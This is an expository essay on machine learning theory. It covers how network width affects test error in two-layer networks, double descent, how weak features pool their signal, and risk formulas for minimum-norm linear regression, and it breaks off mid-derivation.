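# Network width, double descent and signal strength in two-layer networks

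## Two-layer networks, width and test error

A two-layer neural network makes a prediction in two stages. The first layer turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into a list of intermediate numbers, one from each "hidden unit". The second layer multiplies each of them by a weight and adds up the results. The network's width is the number of hidden units. Two-layer networks are one of the simplest kinds of neural network. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) count them among the most popular models in deep learning theory.

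The error on new data often keeps falling as a network gets wider, even after the network is wide enough to reproduce its training data exactly, noise included. This is puzzling because further units have no obvious use at that point, and statisticians long expected such a network to predict badly. Each unit also supplies a smaller part of the prediction in a wider network, since the prediction has to stay on the scale of the labels however many units there are. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example with networks trained on handwritten digits. The relative change in the weights during training shrank as width increased, yet the wider networks classified new digits slightly better.

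### The network and its errors

In the notation of Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, the network is

$$f(x) = \alpha_N \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle).$$

Here $x$ is the input, a vector of dimension $d$. Hidden unit $i$ has a vector of first-layer weights $w_i$, also of dimension $d$, and $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ is the inner product (multiply matching entries, then add). The activation function $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function of one number; a common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The $a_i$ are the output weights and $N$ is the width. The factor $\alpha_N$ sets the overall scale and usually shrinks with width, either as $1/\sqrt{N}$ or as $1/N$. This choice has large consequences when the first layer is trained.

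The training data are $n$ samples $(x_j, y_j)$. Each label $y_j$ is the value of an unknown target function $f_*$ at $x_j$ plus random noise. The training error is the average squared miss on these samples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)^2,$$

and the test error is the expected squared miss $\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{\text{new}} - f(x_{\text{new}}))^2\big]$ on a fresh sample from the same source. Training can only act on the first. The second is the one that matters to anybody using the network, and no network can push it below the variance of the label noise.

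The number of adjustable parameters depends on which layers are trained as well as on the width $N$. If training adjusts only the output weights, there are $N$ parameters. If it adjusts both layers, there are $N(d+1)$, or about $Nd$ for large $d$, because each unit has $d$ first-layer weights and one output weight. For example, a network with 50 hidden units and 100 input dimensions has 50 adjustable parameters if the first layer is fixed and 5,050 if both layers are trained. With 1,000 training samples, it is overparametrised only in the second case, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than samples.

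### Fitting the output weights

With the first layer fixed, $f$ is a weighted sum of $N$ known functions of the input, and fitting it is ordinary linear regression with the hidden units as features. The standard method is ridge regression, which chooses the output weights that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^2 .$$

The second term is the ridge penalty, a cost on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. For any positive $\lambda$ there is exactly one minimiser. "Ridgeless" regression is the limit in which $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. When $N$ is below $n$, that limit is usually just least squares. When $N$ is above $n$, infinitely many weight vectors normally fit the training data exactly, and the limit picks out the one with the smallest squared length: the minimum-norm interpolator. ("Interpolate" here means to fit every training label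 exactly.)

Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the training error fastest, reaches the same solution without a penalty, provided that the output weights start at zero. Each step adds a linear combination of the feature vectors of the $n$ training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the span of those vectors. A component orthogonal to the span would lengthen the weight vector without changing any training prediction, so the only interpolator in the span is also the shortest.

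Gradient descent on this problem ends at the interpolator nearest to its starting point, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that unequal step sizes for different weights change how distance is measured. This effect is called implicit regularisation, because the algorithm selects some exact fits over others even though the objective does not distinguish between them.

### Bias, variance and double descent

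Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh set of $n$ samples. At any given new input the predictions will scatter. Bias is the gap between their average and the truth, and variance is the size of the scatter. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has bias; one that gives a different reading every time you step on it has variance. For squared error, as Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, set out, the expected test error splits exactly into

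$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

In a network with a random first layer, the predictions also vary with the draw of the $w_i$. The part of the test error due to this variation is called the initialisation variance.

The classical account of model size rests on assumptions about how the first two terms behave. A model with few features cannot fit the target closely, so its bias is high. Adding features lowers the bias but makes the fit more sensitive to the particular training set, so the variance rises. The sum is then U-shaped in the number of features, and textbooks advised choosing a model near the minimum.

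Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the U-shaped test error curve to larger models and named the result double descent. An experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits made it popular. As the model grows, the test error falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly. Past the threshold it falls again, often below the lowest point of the original U. The peak comes from poor conditioning, which means that an exact fit at the threshold may require very large weights. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) points to several earlier appearances of the curve, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites a 1989 paper by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier on learning Boolean functions.

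The threshold depends on the parameter count. With a fixed first layer and one output, it is at $N = n$. When both layers are trained, Belkin and colleagues expect exact fitting to need at least as many parameters as samples, which puts the threshold at a width of roughly $n/d$. A network with $K$ outputs needs $K$ times as many parameters. For trained networks, this count is only a rule of thumb, because some nonlinear models can fit $n$ points with fewer than $n$ parameters. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note, however, that such fits tend to be fragile to noise and hard to compute.

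*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent does not refute the bias-variance decomposition, which is an identity and holds at every width where its terms are finite. Double descent contradicts the guess that variance must keep rising. In the linear examples that Dar and colleagues work through, variance drops steeply beyond the threshold, by more than the bias increases. They also give an example in which the error descends a second time but the best model is still a small one on the left of the peak. A second descent alone therefore does not show whether the widest network has the lowest test error.

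Every model to the right of the threshold fits the training data equally well, and Belkin and colleagues proposed that the error comes down again there because wider models can fit the data with a smaller norm. If a set of $N$ features already fits the data, adding another feature with weight zero preserves that fit, so the smallest norm of any exact fit can only stay the same or decrease. In many problems, smaller-norm interpolators are smoother functions. This is a good first intuition, but Dar and colleagues object that it does not explain why fitting pure noise should do so little damage, and that for some data the minimum-norm fit is a terrible one.

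*Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) gives a partial answer. In favourable cases, the fitted function splits into a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that fits the noisy labels but contributes almost nothing away from the training points. Whether a problem is favourable depends on the features and the target, as do most of the results on width below.

### What training does to the first layer

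The simplest case is the random features model, which fixes the first-layer weights at random values and fits only the $N$ output weights. The method began as a way to approximate kernel regression with less computation. Kernel regression predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and the random features model converges to it as $N$ goes to infinity. Everything above about ridge regression and minimum-norm fitting applies exactly. However, the features are unrelated to the task, and training can only reweight them.

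In lazy training both layers may change, but the first-layer weights move so little that the features stay effectively fixed. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, introduced the term for training in which a network behaves throughout like its linearisation, the straight-line approximation to $f$ as a function of the weights around their starting values. For a two-layer network this linearisation contains the random features plus $d$ more for each hidden unit, which come from small changes in $w_i$. Lazy training is therefore also linear regression on fixed features, but with about $Nd$ features instead of $N$. Chizat and colleagues showed that it is caused by the scale of the output, not by great width as many people had thought. If the output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit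 the labels, and almost any smooth model trains lazily. In a wide two-layer network, $\alpha_N = 1/\sqrt{N}$ leads to lazy training, while $\alpha_N = 1/N$ avoids it. They also found that image-recognition networks did worse when made to train lazily, and doubted that lazy training explains deep learning's success.

The remaining possibility is feature learning, in which training moves the first-layer weights far enough to align them with directions that the target depends on. Misiakiewicz and Montanari consider a target that is itself a single hidden unit, $f_*(x) = \sigma(\langle w_*, x\rangle)$, with a smooth, bounded, increasing activation. Gradient descent on a one-unit network learns this target from somewhat more than $d$ samples, while a very wide network in the lazy regime keeps a sizeable error even when the number of samples is any fixed power of $d$. The cause is again the $1/\sqrt{N}$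 scaling rather than the width itself. With $1/N$ scaling, they expect very wide networks to learn such targets from a number of samples proportional to $d$, though part of their argument is heuristic.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that the relation between the scale of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width determines whether an infinitely wide network learns features or keeps them fixed. According to *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026), the fixed-feature regime has a complete theory of training and generalisation, but feature learning has no comparable toolkit. An exact curve of test error against width is therefore much easier to derive when the features are fixed.

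### The proportional limit

Those exact curves mostly come from the proportional limit, in which $N$, $n$ and $d$ all go to infinity while the ratios $N/d$ and $n/d$ stay fixed. A formula for a particular finite network would depend on every random weight and every training sample. In the limit this randomness averages out, and the test error of the random features model converges to a value that depends only on the two ratios and a few summary quantities, such as the noise level, the ridge penalty and the shape of the activation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares simplifying limits in general, including infinite width, to the way physicists let the number of particles and the volume of a gas grow together.

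We let $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow at the same rate because other limits leave out part of the subject. If $N$ goes to infinity first, the network becomes a kernel method and is infinitely far past the interpolation threshold. If $N$ is much smaller than $d$, a rich theory of feature learning is available, but Moniri and Hassani regard such narrow networks as often unrealistic, since modern systems tend to be heavily overparametrised. If $N$ and $n$ grow as clearly different powers of $d$, the analysis of Misiakiewicz and Montanari gives the error far to either side of the threshold, but not at the peak. In the proportional limit, $N/n$ can take any fixed value, including values close to one, so the theory can describe the whole error curve.

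Because the number of samples grows only in proportion to the input dimension $d$, a network with fixed features can recover only the linear part of the target. Recovering even the quadratic part would take on the order of $d^2$ samples. With fewer samples, the nonlinear remainder acts much like extra label noise, even when the labels are clean.

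## Three meanings of signal strength, and why many weak features can beat a few strong ones

The literature uses "signal strength" for a property of the data, a property of the hidden units, and a product of training, and width affects each differently. The claim that "each hidden unit in a wider network carries less of the signal" can therefore mean several things.

### Labels, features and weights

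The label signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the learnable part of the labels divided by the variance of the rest. For a linear target, Mei and Montanari (2020) define it in *The generalization error of random features regression* as the squared length of the target's coefficient vector divided by the variance of the label noise. The ratio is a property of the data and does not depend on the network.

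The signal per feature measures how strongly one hidden unit's output varies with the target, relative to the unit's other variation. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) study a model in which a few unobserved "latent" variables determine the label. Each feature is a weighted sum of those variables plus independent noise of variance one, so the feature's signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of its weight vector.

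Learned alignment is how far training has turned a unit's first-layer weights towards the directions that the target depends on. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, split each weight vector into a part along those directions and a part orthogonal to them. Each step of stochastic gradient descent changes both parts by adding a multiple of the current input to the weights. The multiple depends on the current error, the unit's output weight, the slope of its activation and the output scale, which depends on the width.

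A small example shows that these quantities can change separately. Let the entries of the input $x$ be independent standard Gaussians, and let the target be $s = \langle w_*, x\rangle$, where $w_*$ has length one. The labels are $s$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$. Take one hidden unit whose weight vector also has length one, and let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between that vector and $w_*$. The activation is either linear, $\sigma(t) = t$, or curved, $\sigma(t) = 3t + 4(t^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The squared term of the curved activation is uncorrelated with $s$, so it acts only as noise for a linear readout of this unit.

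| Case | Label signal-to-noise ratio | Squared signal per feature | Alignment $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear unit, $\tau^2 = 0.25$ | 4 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| Same unit, noisier labels ($\tau^2 = 1$) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| Curved activation, $\tau^2 = 0.25$ | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Curved activation, weights turned onto the target | 4 | 0.56 | 1.0 |

The unit in the last row points exactly at the target but has no more signal per feature than the misaligned linear unit in the first row, so ranking the two by the angle of their weights alone would be wrong. The same distinction appears in Mei and Montanari's exact error formula, which takes the label signal-to-noise ratio and the ratio of the activation's linear part to its nonlinear part as separate arguments.

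### The pooling rule

Suppose now that there are $N$ features and that feature $i$ is

$$h_i = m\,s + u_i ,$$

where $s$ has mean zero and variance one, and the noises $u_i$ have variance one and are independent of $s$ and of each other. The squared signal per feature is $m^2$. If $m$ is small, any one feature is a poor predictor. Adding them all up gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^N h_i = N m\, s + \sum_{i=1}^N u_i .$$

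The $N$ copies of the signal have the same sign, so their sum has variance $N^2 m^2$. The noises partly cancel, so their sum has variance only $N$. The signal-to-noise ratio of the total, called the pooled signal, is therefore $N m^2$.

No linear readout improves on a multiple of this sum, because for a given total weight on the signal, equal weights make the noise smallest. With every output weight equal to $b$, the expected squared miss is $(1 - bNm)^2 + b^2 N$. The minimum is at $b = m/(1+Nm^2)$, and substituting that value leaves

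$$\text{unexplained fraction of } s = \frac{1}{1 + N m^2}.$$

In this solution, the output weights shrink with width even if the features do not weaken. Each unit contributes a share $b\,m = m^2/(1+Nm^2)$ of the target, which is about $1/N$ when the pooled signal is large, regardless of $m$. A falling contribution per unit is therefore not evidence that the units have become less informative.

If the features weaken as their number grows, the outcome depends on how fast they weaken. The scalings below are illustrations, not measurements of any network.

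| Squared signal per feature | Unexplained, $N = 100$ | Unexplained, $N = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $m^2 = 1/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| $m^2 = 1/N$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $m^2 = N^{-3/2}$ | 0.91 | 0.99 |

In the top row, $m^2$ drops from 0.1 to 0.01. A single weaker feature leaves 99% of the target unexplained, but ten thousand of them do far better than a hundred stronger ones. In the bottom row, the features weaken too quickly for the larger number of them to compensate. Width helps only if the squared signal per feature falls more slowly than $1/N$.

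Hastie and colleagues derive the same rule for any number of latent variables. In the form given by Misiakiewicz and Montanari, the unexplained fraction is $1/(1+\mu N/d)$ when the features cover $d$ latent directions evenly and each feature has signal-to-noise ratio $\mu$. Each feature divides its signal among $d$ directions, so $m^2$ is $\mu/d$. With $d = 20$ and $\mu = 1$, 20 features leave half the target unexplained and 380 leave 5%. In the proportional limit, $m^2$ shrinks like $1/d$ while $N$ grows like $d$, so the pooled signal approaches a fixed value, which is larger when $N/d$ is higher.

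In this Gaussian model, the unexplained part of the target acts exactly like extra label noise when fitting the readout, so weak pooling lowers the effective label signal-to-noise ratio even though the data are the same. Hastie and colleagues simulated minimum-norm regression with $d = 20$ and found that, beyond the interpolation threshold, test error fell steadily as the number of features grew. They attribute this to each feature being a noisy measurement of the latent variables, so that adding features averages out the noise. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (2025) uses the same latent-variable model and also sets the number of features and the signal-to-noise ratio separately.

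There is some evidence of pooling in trained networks, but it comes from deep image classifiers, not two-layer networks. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found that neurons in the last hidden layer tend to split into groups that carry identical information and differ only by statistically independent noise. Above a critical width, the number of groups grows in proportion to the width. They saw this only when training was regularised and the training error had reached zero, so width alone does not produce it. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that test error approaches its large-width value roughly as one over the square root of the width. The standard deviation of an average of independent noises shrinks at the same rate.

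### When the features share their noise

The pooling rule relies on the noise in different units cancelling, and nothing in a real network guarantees that. A hidden unit's "noise" is its response to aspects of the input that do not help to predict the target, and other units may respond to the same aspects. If $N$ units with the curved activation above all pointed exactly at the target, they would be $N$ copies of one unit, and pooling them would gain nothing.

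Neuroscientists have studied the same problem in populations of nerve cells. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, review the case in which every pair of noises has the same positive correlation $c$. In the notation used here, the pooled signal becomes

$$\frac{N m^2}{1 + (N-1)c},$$

which levels off at $m^2/c$ instead of growing for ever. They take $c = 0.1$ as a typical value for neurons in the cortex and retina. With $m^2 = 1$, a hundred such neurons have a pooled signal of 9 instead of 100, and a thousand have 10 instead of 1,000.

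When features weaken with width, a much smaller correlation is enough to reverse the result. With $m^2 = 1/\sqrt{N}$ as before and $c = 0.01$, the unexplained fraction is 0.17 for $N = 100$ and 0.50 for $N = 10{,}000$, so the wider network is clearly worse.

Training can create shared variation of this kind. Demir and Doğan simulated a two-layer network with 1,000 units and 1,000 input dimensions. After training, a single pattern shared across units accounted for about 5.5% of the variance in the part of the first-layer weights orthogonal to the target, compared with at most about 0.4% for the random initial weights. Freezing the orthogonal directions during training improved the predictions. *An unsupervised tour* also reports that widening only the last layer of a narrow deep network hardly changed the test error, whereas widening the whole network lowered it. Widening only the last layer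 probably had little effect because the extra units recombined the same few inputs and so shared their noise.

Correlated noise does not always do harm, though. With $d$ linear units with generic weights in $d$ input dimensions, the readout can recover $s$ exactly by solving $d$ linear equations, even though the units' noises are heavily correlated. The pooling rule, if it treated those noises as independent, would predict that about half the target stays unexplained. Even a feature with no signal can help if it shares noise with an informative feature and the readout uses it to subtract that noise.

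Shared noise limits pooling only when it looks like a change in the signal itself, raising or lowering every feature in proportion to its $m$. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, discuss the formula for this case. Shared noise of strength $\epsilon$ along the signal direction reduces a pooled signal of $I_0$ to $I_0/(1+\epsilon I_0)$, which can never exceed $1/\epsilon$. They analysed recordings of roughly 18,000 to 21,000 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice. The large noise components overlapped with the signal, but too little to impose a ceiling. In the mouse they describe in most detail, the extrapolated information grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, slower than for independent neurons but without bound. They also warn that a curve with a ceiling can fit finite data well even when no ceiling exists,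 and the same caution applies to plateaus in plots of test error against width.

### When the readout has to be learned

The pooling rule also assumes the readout already has the right weights, but a network has to estimate them from $n$ samples.

*Interpolating Predictors in High-Dimensional Factor Regression* (Bunea, Strimas-Mackey and Wegkamp, 2020) analyses the minimum-norm interpolator when the features are noisy measurements of a few latent factors. Its bound on the bias is proportional to $N/(n\,\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the pooled signal of the weakest factor. With a single factor, $\xi = N m^2$, so the width cancels and the bound is of order $1/(n m^2)$. This bound guarantees a small bias only if $m^2$ is well above $1/n$, however many features there are. For an overparametrised network, this is stricter than the pooling rule's threshold of $1/N$.

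Conversely, they show that the interpolator does no better than always predicting zero if the effective rank of the features is much larger than $n$. The effective rank is the features' total variance divided by the variance in their strongest direction. With one factor and a large pooled signal, it is about $1/m^2$, so the dividing line is again at $m^2 \approx 1/n$.

This changes the favourable example, $m^2 = 1/\sqrt{N}$, if the number of samples $n$ stays at 100. The squared signal per feature equals $1/n$ at $N = 10{,}000$ and a tenth of that at $N = 1{,}000{,}000$. At the larger width, a perfect readout would leave only 0.1% of the target unexplained, but the learned readout's predictions shrink towards zero.

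Shrinkage does less harm in classification, because only the sign of the prediction matters and a prediction that has shrunk towards zero can still have the right sign. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, bound the error of the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the two classes of training points by the widest possible gap. In the notation used here, the bound is the rate of label noise plus $\exp(-\kappa N m^4)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $n$ fixed, the exponential term vanishes as the width grows if $m^2$ falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{N}$. When $m^2 = 1/\sqrt{N}$, as in the example, $N m^4$ equals one at every width, so the bound never improves.

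Real features are also unlikely to be equally good. In a simulation by Chatterji and Long with 100 training samples and 5% of the labels corrupted, 100 features each agreed with the true label 70% of the time and the rest were random. As the number of features rose from 100 to 3,000, the test error first fell and then rose, while the training error stayed at zero. The useless features help at first because the classifier can use them to fit the wrong labels with little damage to its predictions on other examples, but eventually there are so many that they outweigh the useful ones.

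Pooling is no help if training has not found the features in the first place. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, consider a target that is itself a wide two-layer network, with output weights $v_i$ and an odd activation such as tanh. By a heuristic calculation that agrees with their simulations, the direction of target unit $i$ is learnable only if

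$$\frac{(n/d)\,v_i^2}{\Delta + \varepsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold set by the activation, where $\Delta$ is the variance of the label noise and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining test error. If the target consists of $M$ equally important units, each $v_i^2$ is $1/M$, and each direction has to pass the threshold on its own strength. Directions that fall short do not add up to something learnable; together they act as extra noise. In their experiments with a target of 100 units of unequal importance, trained networks much wider than the number of learnable directions overfitted and predicted worse than narrower ones.

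## Linear regression and the cost of spreading a signal over more features

The random features model is linear regression on the hidden units, so plain linear regression, with the inputs themselves as features, shows most simply how an extra feature changes the error. It already has a double descent curve, with a formula short enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the target is a weighted sum of the features and that the labels add noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The fit is least squares when $N$ is below $n$ and the minimum-norm interpolator when $N$ is above $n$.

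### Why the error peaks when N equals n

Put the training data in a matrix $\Phi$ with one row for each of the $n$ samples and one column for each of the $N$ features. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, explains the peak through the singular values of this matrix. Each singular value $s_k$ measures how far the training samples spread out along one direction $v_k$ in feature space. The fitted weights are

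$$\hat a = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{s_k}\, v_k \,\langle u_k, y\rangle ,$$

where $y$ is the list of training labels and $u_k$ is the pattern across samples that goes with $v_k$.

The division by $s_k$ does the damage. Suppose that the training samples hardly vary along $v_k$. The labels still contain some noise in the pattern $u_k$, and fitting it takes a very large weight along $v_k$. A new input usually varies along $v_k$ as much as along any other direction, so the large weight multiplies a number of ordinary size and the prediction lands far from the truth. At a new input with feature vector $h$, the noise adds a variance of

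$$\sigma^2 \sum_k \frac{\langle h, v_k\rangle^2}{s_k^2}.$$

*Memorizing without overfitting* (Rocks and Mehta, 2020) traces the peak to the same poorly sampled directions, both in linear regression and in networks with a random first layer.

Adding features first creates such directions and then removes them. McKelvey uses a standard matrix theorem to show that an extra column cannot raise the smallest singular value while $N$ is below $n$, and cannot lower it once $N$ has reached $n$. Below the threshold, the fit has to distinguish all the columns using the same $n$ samples, and close to $N = n$ some combination of columns is almost zero on every sample. Above the threshold, the fit has to distinguish the $n$ samples, and each extra feature is another way in which they can differ.

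Away from the threshold, the smallest singular value for independent Gaussian features is roughly $|\sqrt{N} - \sqrt{n}|$. With $n = 100$, it is about 2.9 at $N = 50$, 0.5 at both $N = 90$ and $N = 110$, and 4.1 at $N = 200$. The noise along the worst direction grows as the inverse square of this value, so it is about seventy times as strong at $N = 110$ as at $N = 200$.

The recovery is easiest to check with a single training sample. If $n = 1$, the minimum-norm weights are $h\,y/\lVert h\rVert^2$, and label noise $\epsilon$ shifts them by a vector of squared length $\epsilon^2/\lVert h\rVert^2$. For $N$ independent standard Gaussian features, this squared length averages $\sigma^2/(N-2)$ when $N$ is at least 3. With one or two features the average is infinite, because $\lVert h\rVert$ is close to zero too often. With eleven features it is only $\sigma^2/9$, because $\lVert h\rVert$ is close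 to zero only when all eleven entries are, which almost never happens.

The theorem gives the possible location of a peak but not its height. McKelvey constructs a sequence of sinusoidal features whose columns in $\Phi$ stay orthogonal and equal in length up to $N = n$, so all the singular values are equal and no direction is poorly sampled. Adding the same features in a different order can make $\Phi$ nearly singular at the threshold.

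Trained networks show a similar pattern. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) examines the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which takes the place of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ when all the weights are trainable. It reports that, on three datasets, the smallest 0.5% of the Hessian's eigenvalues account for at least 60% of the trace of its inverse near the threshold. That trace enters a lower bound on the test error, so its link to the error is less direct than in linear regression.

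### The price of a fixed signal on more features

Hastie and colleagues worked out the error for isotropic features, which are independent with mean zero and variance one, so that no direction in feature space is special. Write $g = N/n$, and let the total signal $r^2$ be the squared length of the target's weight vector. The risk is the test error without the unavoidable label noise $\sigma^2$. As $N$ and $n$ grow with $g$ fixed, it approaches

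$$R(g) = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g < 1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{g-1} & g > 1. \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the risk is entirely fitted noise. Above it, the risk is the sum of a noise term, $\sigma^2/(g-1)$, which falls as the conditioning recovers, and a lost-signal term, $r^2(1-1/g)$. Signal is lost because the minimum-norm weights must lie in the span of the $n$ training vectors, which is an $n$-dimensional subspace of an $N$-dimensional space. No direction is special, so on average this subspace captures a share $n/N = 1/g$ of the signal, and the fit sets the rest to zero.

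The table below uses $r^2 = 9$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Its last column is the squared length of the fitted weight vector, which Hastie and colleagues also give as $r^2 + \sigma^2 g/(1-g)$ below the threshold and $r^2/g + \sigma^2/(g-1)$ above it.

| $g = N/n$ | Lost signal | Noise | Risk | Squared length of fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 18.2 |
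| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| limit $g \to \infty$ | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 9. The interpolator has a higher risk than this at $g = 1.1$, and a lower one only when $g$ exceeds 1.125. Its risk then falls to 5 before rising back towards 9 as the fitted weights shrink towards zero.

To find the dip, set the derivative of the second formula to zero:

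$$\frac{r^2}{g^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{(g-1)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{g-1}{g} = \frac{\sigma}{r} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}},$$

where $\text{SNR} = r^2/\sigma^2$ is the label signal-to-noise ratio. Solving for $g$ gives

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}-1},$$

which is $3/2$ in the example. The left side of the condition, $(g-1)/g$, is always below one, so a solution exists only if the SNR exceeds one. With weaker labels, the risk falls all the way to the right but stays above $r^2$, and the interpolator never does better than predicting zero. Substituting the solution back gives a risk of $2r\sigma - \sigma^2$ at the dip, which improves on the zero prediction by $(r-\sigma)^2$. Cleaner labels move the dip towards the threshold: it is at $g = 2$ for an SNR of 4 and at $g \approx 1.1$ for an SNR of 100.

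In this model, risk is lowest when the signal sits on few features, with plenty of samples for each. Spreading the same signal over more features loses no information, since someone who knew the right weights could still predict the target perfectly. The risk is higher because the model has to learn the weights from $n$ samples, which determine only $n$ directions, however many the signal occupies.

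The example also shows that the smaller norm of the fit does not fully explain how the error changes past the threshold. From $g = 1.5$ to $g = 3$, the squared length of the weights falls from 8 to 3.5 while the risk rises. *The φ Curve* (2025) replaces the number of features on the horizontal axis with this norm. Double descent then disappears, though a transition between the two regimes remains. The isotropic formulas show why the norm alone cannot describe both regimes, since a squared length of 10 corresponds to a risk of 1 at $g = 0.5$ and a risk of 5.3 at $g \approx 1.32$.

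### Features that bring part of the signal with them

Real features seldom contain the whole signal from the start. *Two models of double descent for weak features* begins with a fixed pool of $D$ independent Gaussian features, all of which may influence the label, and fits a random selection of $N$ of them. The influence of the others acts as extra label noise, so each added feature turns a little noise into signal. The resulting formula is exact for finite $N$ and $n$. For $N \ge n+2$, the expected test error, this time with the label noise included, rearranges to

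$$r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{D}\right) + \sigma^2 + \left[r^2\left(1-\frac{N}{D}\right)+\sigma^2\right]\frac{n}{N-n-1}.$$

Only the last term depends on $N$. As the selection grows, the signal missing from it shrinks and the signal lost inside it grows, but their sum stays at $r^2(1-n/D)$. The second descent therefore comes entirely from a fall in amplified noise. There is less noise to amplify, and the better-conditioned data matrix amplifies it less.

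With $D = 100$, $n = 40$, $r^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, the test error is about 25 at $N = 42$, 1.6 at $N = 60$ and 0.67 at $N = 100$. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 1.04. Using all $D$ features is best whenever the SNR exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$, which is about 1.7 here.

This is consistent with the isotropic result. The curve keeps falling only because there are no more than $D$ features to use. If the same signal were spread over 1,000 features, using all of them would give a test error of 1.00, hardly better than predicting zero.

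The result also depends on selecting features at random. The same work contrasts this with a "prescient" choice that adds the most useful features first. With that choice, if the squared weights fall as $1/j^2$, the exact formula gives a minimum of about 0.12 at 14 features, far below the 0.67 for all hundred. Using every feature is a good policy when one cannot tell which features matter.

A second model in the same work uses Fourier features and has no label noise, but its error still diverges at the threshold because the missing part of the signal acts as noise in the fit. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) has since extended this analysis to noisy data, with formulas for finite and infinite sizes.

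Hastie and colleagues also consider an infinite pool of features, where the missing share of the signal falls as $(1+g)^{-a}$. The risk can then be lowest at a finite width past the threshold. For $a = 1$ and the earlier values $r^2 = 9$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, their formula gives a minimum risk of about 8.1 near $g = 4.5$, after which the risk rises toward 9. Each new feature still adds a direction for the fit to learn, and eventually this raises the risk more than the extra signal lowers it.

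### Features that measure the same thing again

In the latent-variable model of Hastie and colleagues, each new feature is instead another noisy measurement of the same $d$ hidden factors. By the pooling rule, adding features makes the combined estimate of the factors more accurate. The exact formula also accounts for having to learn the readout. The table below evaluates it for five samples per hidden factor, a feature signal-to-noise ratio of one, and the same $r^2 = 9$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ as before. The risk here includes error from the part of the target that even a perfect readout could not recover from the features.

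| $g = N/n$ | Isotropic risk | Latent-factor risk | Not recoverable from the features | Lost in the fit | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| limit $g \to \infty$ | 9.0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The fit still loses some signal, and the loss grows with $N$, but it levels off at 0.38 instead of rising to 9. This is because the hidden factors occupy $d$ directions in feature space, and the features' variance along each of them is $1 + N/d$, which grows with every added feature, while the variance along the other directions stays at one. The useful directions therefore become easier to identify from the training samples as $N$ grows. Isotropic features have the same variance in every direction, so their variance doesn't help the fit distinguish the useful directions from the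 rest.

The limit has a simple form. Write $z_i$ for the hidden factors of sample $i$. With very many features, the inner product of the feature vectors of samples $i$ and $j$ approaches

$$\frac{N}{d}\Big(\langle z_i, z_j\rangle + d\,\mathbf{1}[i=j]\Big),$$

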